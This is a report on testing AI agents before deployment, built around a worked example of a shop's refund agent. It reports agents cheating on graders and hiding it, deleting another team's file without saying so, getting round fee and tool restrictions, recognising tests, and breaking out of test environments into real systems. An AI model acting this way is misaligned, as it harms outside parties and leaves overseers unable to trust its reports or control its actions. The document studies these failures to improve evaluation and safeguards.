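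Leaked tasks push scores up. The problems in SWE-bench Verified and their human fixes are public, so a model may have seen the answers in its training data. A very high score can be a sign of such a leak. If 5% of tasks had tests that no agent could pass from the description alone, an agent that hadn't seen the answers could hardly score above 95%. Developers can also tune an agent to a known benchmark, as autonomous vehicle developers tuned planners to a home simulator.

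Testing models on new tasks is a partial check on whether they rely on what people have written about older ones. Epoch's researchers tested models on Slay the Spire, a strategy game that has been on sale for nearly a decade, and on its 2026 sequel. At the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its games in the original and 35% in the sequel. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the sequel's hardest setting is easier, but they make it unlikely that the model won only because of what people had written about the older game. Gray Swan, an AI security company, instead keeps its test items private.

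### Agents that exploit the grader

An agent can also pass without doing the task. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) measured how often this happens in hacking challenges, where an agent has to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The study gave 22 models 23 challenges under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. Under the ordinary instructions, the models passed in 41.5% of runs but solved the challenge honestly in only 26.1%, so more than a third of the passes involved cheating. All but one of the models cheated, by searching the internet for published solutions or reading the flag from the test system's files.

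Cheating can change the ranking because some models cheat much more than others. Scores in the study were up to five times too high. A model that passed 40% of the challenges, but only 8% without cheating, would outrank one that passed 30% and never cheated.

Telling the models not to cheat helped but didn't solve the problem. The strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still got passes by cheating, and four cheated more under at least one of the stricter prompts. Testers also can't rely on asking the agent afterwards whether it cheated. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cyber tasks, all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it.

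Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat at ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

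| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Testers ran each variant of a scenario five times. If every scenario had only one variant, each model would have 125 runs, and a rate of 0.8% would mean that it cheated in one of them. That result is compatible with a true rate as high as about 4%, so the order of the leading models is uncertain. Chance can't explain the gap between them and the last two. The difference between Google's two models shows that a customer can infer little from the developer's name.

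A cheated pass overstates what the agent can do, and it also gives a little evidence about how the agent behaves when an improper shortcut is available. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that such an agent will be more dangerous when more is at stake. InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site, describes an incident that lends this view some support. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. But Gray Swan's percentages come from 25 scenarios that its researchers wrote, and nobody can convert them into a rate of harmful acts in real use.

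### Agents that recognise a test

A language model may notice signs that it is being tested, such as a made-up company name or an oddly neat task, and behave differently, whereas a driving system has no reason to drive more carefully in a simulator. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 10% of ordinary jobs but in only 1% of jobs it thinks are tests. If it recognises four out of five tests, the testers will measure a rate of 2.8%, little more than a quarter of the rate in ordinary jobs.

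Test recognition and leakage can occur together, because a model that identifies the benchmark may also be able to find the answers. Anthropic has investigated both in BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches, and Wilson (2026) lists this case in *What I learned from cheating clankers*.

Tests can also make an agent look more dangerous than it would be in use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four evaluations in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Claude may have attacked those systems partly because it thought they were part of the simulation. If so, the incidents exaggerate how often it would do the same in work it knew was real.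 They are still a serious warning, because an agent that mistakes a real system for a simulated one can do real damage.

### Harm that a task score leaves out

In October 2026 Anthropic reported milder cases from both evaluations and everyday work inside the company. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
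- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have.
- It got round a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It judged the real-world impact to be minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

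An ordinary grader might have counted some of these actions as successes. Suppose an agent has to compile a table from a public agency's website, and some of the figures are behind a fee. A grader that checks whether the table is complete would pass an agent that got round the fee and fail one that stopped and explained the problem. A developer who trained or selected agents by this score would favour the agent that got round the fee, and the score would not count the agency's lost income.

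In the following invented example, two agents attempt 1,000 tasks each.

| Outcome | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Completed, no unauthorised action | 780 | 800 |
| Completed, with an unauthorised action | 60 | 2 |
| Failed, no unauthorised action | 150 | 197 |
| Failed, with an unauthorised action | 10 | 1 |

Agent A has the higher task score, 84.0% to B's 80.2%, but B completes more tasks properly and takes only three unauthorised actions to A's 70. METR's and Epoch's studies are evidence about capability, because they compare scores with whether the work was good enough. A customer can't use them to judge which of these two agents is safer to give access to a company's accounts. That requires reading what the agents did during their runs, including the ones that failed.

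Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the break-ins partly to poor operational security and partly to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. More skill at the task wouldn't correct either fault and could make the harm worse, because a more skilful agent can get past more barriers.

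Misconduct rates are even harder to extrapolate from a test to ordinary use than success rates. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a capture-the-flag exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%). In its September assessment, by contrast, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found only the four incidents it already knew of.

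Neither figure shows how often the model would act harmfully when customers use it. AISI gave the model a hacking task, deliberately allowed it internet access and ran it without the cyber safeguards that come with general releases. Most of Anthropic's transcripts probably gave the model no chance to reach an outside system, since the first scan found signs of internet access or other reasons for a closer look in only 9.2 million of them. A useful rate would divide the number of harmful actions by the number of jobs in which the agent could have taken one, just as a count of school bus violations means little without the number of stopped buses the cars encountered.

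The search can also miss cases. Anthropic's first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set of runs with internet access, and the company didn't find the fourth incident, from January, until August. AISI has since stopped giving agents internet access by default in its cyber tests. This protects outsiders but makes the tests less like the conditions in which many customers will use the agents.

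## How the driving record applies to deciding when an AI agent is ready

Suppose an online shop wants an AI agent to handle refunds. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, the agent finds the order, checks the shop's rules, and pays the refund, refuses it or passes the request to staff. The shop gets 10,000 refund requests a month. In a sandbox copy of the shop's systems, the agent handles 950 of 1,000 test requests correctly, a score of 95%. The example is invented, but the checks below are based on what worked and what failed with driving systems.

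### What a score of 95% permits

If the test requests are a random sample from a larger set, the agent would probably handle between 93.5% and 96% of the whole set correctly. That is a good reason to start a trial in which staff check every refund, but not to let the agent pay customers unchecked. Even if it did as well with real customers, it would make 500 mistakes a month. The score doesn't distinguish harmless delays from payments to the wrong person.

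The score also doesn't show whether the agent fails on the same requests each time. Suppose a steady agent always fails on the same 50 of 1,000 test requests, while an erratic one has a 5% chance of failing on any request, so both score about 95%. If the shop runs the test five times, the steady agent gets 950 requests right all five times, and the erratic one only about 774. The shop could learn to send the steady agent's problem requests to staff, but it couldn't do that for the erratic one. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, 2026) gave 15 models each task five times and found that agents able to solve a task often didn't solve it every time. The newest models they tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have stronger successors.

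### Limits that the agent can't change

The shop first defines the agent's operational design domain. The agent may handle orders from the past 90 days and refunds of up to $200, and it may send money only to the card the customer used. Staff handle everything else.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposes extending operational design domains from vehicles to AI in general. Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess a general-purpose model's risks across every possible use, so each application needs its own assessment. Aviation regulators similarly approve particular aircraft designs rather than aircraft in general. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) applies operational design domains to agents that run equipment at large research facilities. An agent acts alone only within set limits, such as a range of beam energies,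 and hands control back to a person when conditions fall outside those limits.

A written limit is weak if the agent can ignore it. Rabanser and colleagues mention that Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, therefore want a separate program, which the agent can't disable, to check every action with an outside effect. In the shop, the payment software itself would reject a refund of $201 or a payment to a new card.

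### The same requests, handled twice

In the supervised trial, the agent works on 4,000 real requests, and staff approve or stop each refund before it is paid. Engineers copy every request into the sandbox, along with the order and the shop's rules at that moment, and run the same version of the agent there. Graders then judge both results without knowing which is which.

When staff stop the agent, the engineers estimate what it would have done next as Waymo did with takeovers, by letting it continue in a copy of its working environment. They run each replay several times and average the results, because the agent may act differently each time. Staff stop the agent on 600 requests, and the replays suggest that 350 of those would have ended in a mistake. A later audit finds another 50 mistakes that staff had approved. The agent's estimated failure count is therefore 400, or 10% of all requests.

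| | Right in real use | Wrong in real use |
|---|---|---|
| Right in the sandbox | 3,520 | 280 |
| Wrong in the sandbox | 80 | 120 |

The sandbox score is again 95%, but the agent gets only 90% of real requests right, and the sandbox misses 280 of the 400 real failures. Those 280 cases are the most useful result of the trial, because engineers can learn from them what the sandbox lacks, such as customers who may send a photograph of a receipt instead of an order number. The correlation between sandbox and real failures is about 0.38, so with the control variates that Luo and colleagues used for driving, even unlimited sandbox runs would reduce the variance of the estimated failure rate by only about 15%.

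Staff approved 50 of the 400 mistakes, and they may miss more as the trial goes on. In Physics Today's *Missy Cummings strives to make self-driving cars safer* (2026), Cummings describes an experiment in which people drove a simulator for four hours and their brain activity dropped, on average, after about 20 minutes. Staff may lose concentration too when nine out of ten refunds they review are correct. The shop can measure this by adding refunds it knows are wrong and counting how many the staff catch.

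### Mistakes per 10,000 requests

The shop also needs a human benchmark, so it has the same graders judge a large random sample of refunds that staff handled before the shop introduced the agent.

| Mistakes per 10,000 requests | Agent | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Needless delay or handover | 600 | 700 |
| Wrong amount, or refund wrongly refused | 390 | 250 |
| Another customer's order refunded, or personal data disclosed | 10 | 2 |
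| Total | 1,000 | 952 |

The agent's total is nearly as good as the staff's, but it made severe mistakes at five times their rate. That estimate is based on only four severe mistakes in 4,000 requests, so the agent's true rate could be anywhere from slightly above the staff's to about 13 times as high. The two rates are unlikely to be equal, because an agent with the staff's rate would make four or more severe mistakes in that many requests only about 1% of the time.

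Rabanser and colleagues found the same kind of mistake in the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, where wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. The most recent models broke the rules least, and severe violations were rare. The researchers still left safety out of their overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% could still have a good average score.

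*What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?* (Koopman, 2025) similarly treats safety as a set of limits that a system must meet, not a single risk figure to minimise. The shop would therefore need a limit for each row of the table, so that fewer delays can't make up for more disclosures of personal data. The table also needs to cover what the agent tells customers. Pan and colleagues cite a Canadian tribunal case that arose after an Air Canada chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares.

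### Failures too rare to wait for

Suppose the payment system times out once in 5,000 requests, and an agent that retries may pay twice. The trial of 4,000 requests had a 45% chance of including no timeouts, so the engineers stage 3,000 of them in the sandbox, with varied orders and amounts. If the agent never pays twice, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about one double payment per 1,000 timeouts, or one per five million requests.

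That bound holds only if real timeouts resemble the staged ones, so the engineers should also trigger a few timeouts on the real payment system, using the shop's own cards. Waymo repeated some of its simulated emergencies on a track for the same reason.

Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail at random in their tests, and most models coped well. The models were more sensitive to changes in wording, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription", so the shop should test each rare case in many phrasings. Koopman recommends special testing, early in a car's design, of how it handles school buses, which have their own rules, because trouble there would be an early warning about the whole design. The shop's equivalent might be a refund to the family of a customer who has died.

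### Changes of model

Pan and colleagues warn that evidence about an agent can stop being valid when a developer changes the model, instructions, tools or documents it relies on. Driving has the same problem, since Waymo's school bus fault came with a software update. The shop can rerun its 4,000 stored requests overnight after each change, but it also needs new ones each time so that engineers don't fit the agent to the old ones.

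Severe mistakes take much longer to check. To show that a new model makes them no more often than the staff, who make 2 per 10,000 requests, the shop would need about 15,000 supervised requests with no severe mistakes, which is six weeks of its entire business. If the supplier replaces the model every two months, the shop will spend most of that time testing. It could keep an old model for longer, or hide customers' addresses from the agent, which would prevent any model from disclosing them.

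### Release in stages

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an agent meet minimum standards for consistency and safety before it moves from a sandboxed pilot to real use, and stricter ones as it gets more autonomy. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when nobody checks its work. Pan and colleagues would start with tasks that a person confirms and block irreversible actions until the safeguards have worked in the field.

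The shop might first let the agent draft refunds, then let it pay refunds of up to $50 after a day's delay in which staff can cancel, and later refunds of up to $200. It should also decide in advance what would make it withdraw the agent. Austin's school district asked Waymo to suspend service while school buses were picking up and dropping off students, and Waymo refused. Koopman has since proposed a system like penalty points on a driving licence, in which repeated dangerous violations would force a company to stop operating or shrink its operational design domain.

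An agent that handles all 10,000 requests and is as good as the staff makes an average of two severe mistakes a month. If the shop set the threshold for withdrawing an agent at two a month, it would withdraw this one in about 59% of months. With a threshold of six, it would withdraw such an agent about once in five years, but an agent that averages ten severe mistakes a month would reach the threshold in 93% of months.

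### Where agents differ from cars

A refund agent has a narrow job, but many agents can use any website or program on a computer, so nobody can list every situation in which they are permitted to act. Koopman raises a similar problem for vehicles, because the usual definition of a safety case assumes a given operating environment, while real ones change and nobody can define them completely. Limits on what the agent can do still work, because a company can restrict its passwords, spending and file access without predicting every task.

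Deliberate attacks are a bigger problem for the comparison with driving. Few road users look for scenes that make a car fail, but customers have a reason to look for requests that trick the agent. Suppose a certain phrase makes the agent refund goods that nobody returned, and it occurs by accident in one request in 100,000. It would cause one bad refund every ten months, until someone posted it online and 300 people used it in a day. Past failure rates would then not predict future losses. Payment limits would still help, since 300 refunds capped at $50 each would total at most $15,000, and a daily cap would reduce that further. Testing the agent with deliberate tricks becomes more important than testing it on random samples of ordinary requests.

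An agent may also behave better when it recognises a test. Copies of real requests should be harder to recognise as tests than invented requests. If the agent breaks more rules in real use than on the copies, paired tests may reveal the difference. Replays are less trustworthy if the agent can tell that the payment system is a copy. Random audits of completed refunds don't have this problem, because everything the agent saw was real.

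Some agents do work that people never did, such as checking every refund a shop made in the past ten years for fraud. Without a human benchmark, the shop would have to set an absolute limit, for example on how many honest customers the agent accuses. Even a good benchmark may not settle whether people accept a system. Koopman expects society to compare robotaxis with human drivers incident by incident rather than by overall statistics.

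In other respects, agents are easier to test than cars. The sandbox can run the same database software as the shop, while a simulated tyre only approximates a real one. The shop can also record everything the agent reads and does, and it can cancel a delayed payment, whereas nobody can undo a crash. But an agent may be unable to reverse its own mistakes. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly describes a coding agent that lost a user's files and couldn't restore them when asked, partly because its record of where they were no longer matched the computer. A shop therefore needs backups and cancellations that don't depend on the agent. Even with these, it can't take back a customer's address that the agent has disclosed.

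### Other lessons drawn from driving

Cummings's *Deploying AI* applies lessons from driverless cars to "any kind of algorithmic decision maker", including the lesson that maintaining AI matters as much as creating it. In IEEE Spectrum, Cummings called on regulators to set operating limits for AI systems and issue permits based on those limits. Koopman also uses robotaxi examples to teach about AI that controls other machines, according to the Autonomous Vehicle Technology Expo (2026).

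In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss the idea that developers can fix failures in cars and travel-booking agents only after those failures happen in real use. Waiting for failures takes time, and people may not want to be the test subjects. The refund trial suggests that the delay depends on how severe the failures are. A month is long enough to find hundreds of wrong refund amounts, but too short to measure severe mistakes well.

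Researchers who borrow from safety engineering disagree about which of its methods to use. Pan and colleagues adapt failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list how each part can fail, why, and what would detect it. Khlaaf considers this method unsuitable for AI because it comes from hardware, where parts wear out or break at random. Software fails because of its design, so it fails again whenever the same conditions return. The shop can still use failure rates if it keeps in mind that they depend on its mix of requests as much as on the agent.

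### Safety cases for AI

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) urged developers of the most capable models to start writing safety cases and to commit to using them in release decisions. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their safety policies. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) notes that research on safety cases for general-purpose models has focused almost entirely on large-scale risks. That research would give little help to a shop trying to prevent its AI agent from issuing wrong refunds.

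Feakins and colleagues think AI safety cases have lost much of what made safety cases useful in other industries. Many rest on tests that found no dangerous behaviour in a finished model. Aircraft engineers test how an engine survives a bird strike, but their safety case also rests on decisions they made throughout the engine's design. A trial in which the refund agent made no payments to a new card would be weaker evidence than payment software that can't make them.

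Some critics reject the comparison with engineering altogether. Aircraft consist of many parts that engineers understand and can test separately, while an agent depends mainly on one model whose workings nobody fully understands. People, or the model itself, may also work against the safeguards. Feakins and colleagues report that the AI safety researcher Greenblatt has a different objection. Heunderstands safety cases as distorting developers' thinking, and argues that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence from the start of development. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?* reports that researchers in the field disagreed about whether safety cases would do much good.

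These objections are strongest for a very capable model that might hide its intentions, because such a model would behave well during a trial. They are weaker for a refund agent with a spending limit, since the limit holds whatever the agent intends.

### Incident reports and outside evaluators

AI developers have begun to publish incident reports. Pan and colleagues cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute on cyber tests that went wrong in 2026. Such reports help others avoid the same fault, but no one can calculate a failure rate for ordinary use from them.

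California's disengagement data show that counts alone can mislead. Pan and colleagues analysed the two years to November 2019, in which Waymo reported 224 disengagements and Zoox 58, although Waymo's rate per mile was only about a seventh of Zoox's. Waymo's rate also seemed to fall by about 2% a month, but its disengagements came in clusters, and once the researchers allowed for this, they couldn't distinguish the trend from no change. The shop's reports should therefore give the number of requests, the version of the agent and the severity of each mistake, and note when one fault, such as a misread price list, caused many mistakes at once.

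Anthropic and OpenAI now also let outside evaluators, including METR, work inside their companies. These evaluators could record the developer's predicted failure rate before a release and compare it with the incidents that follow.
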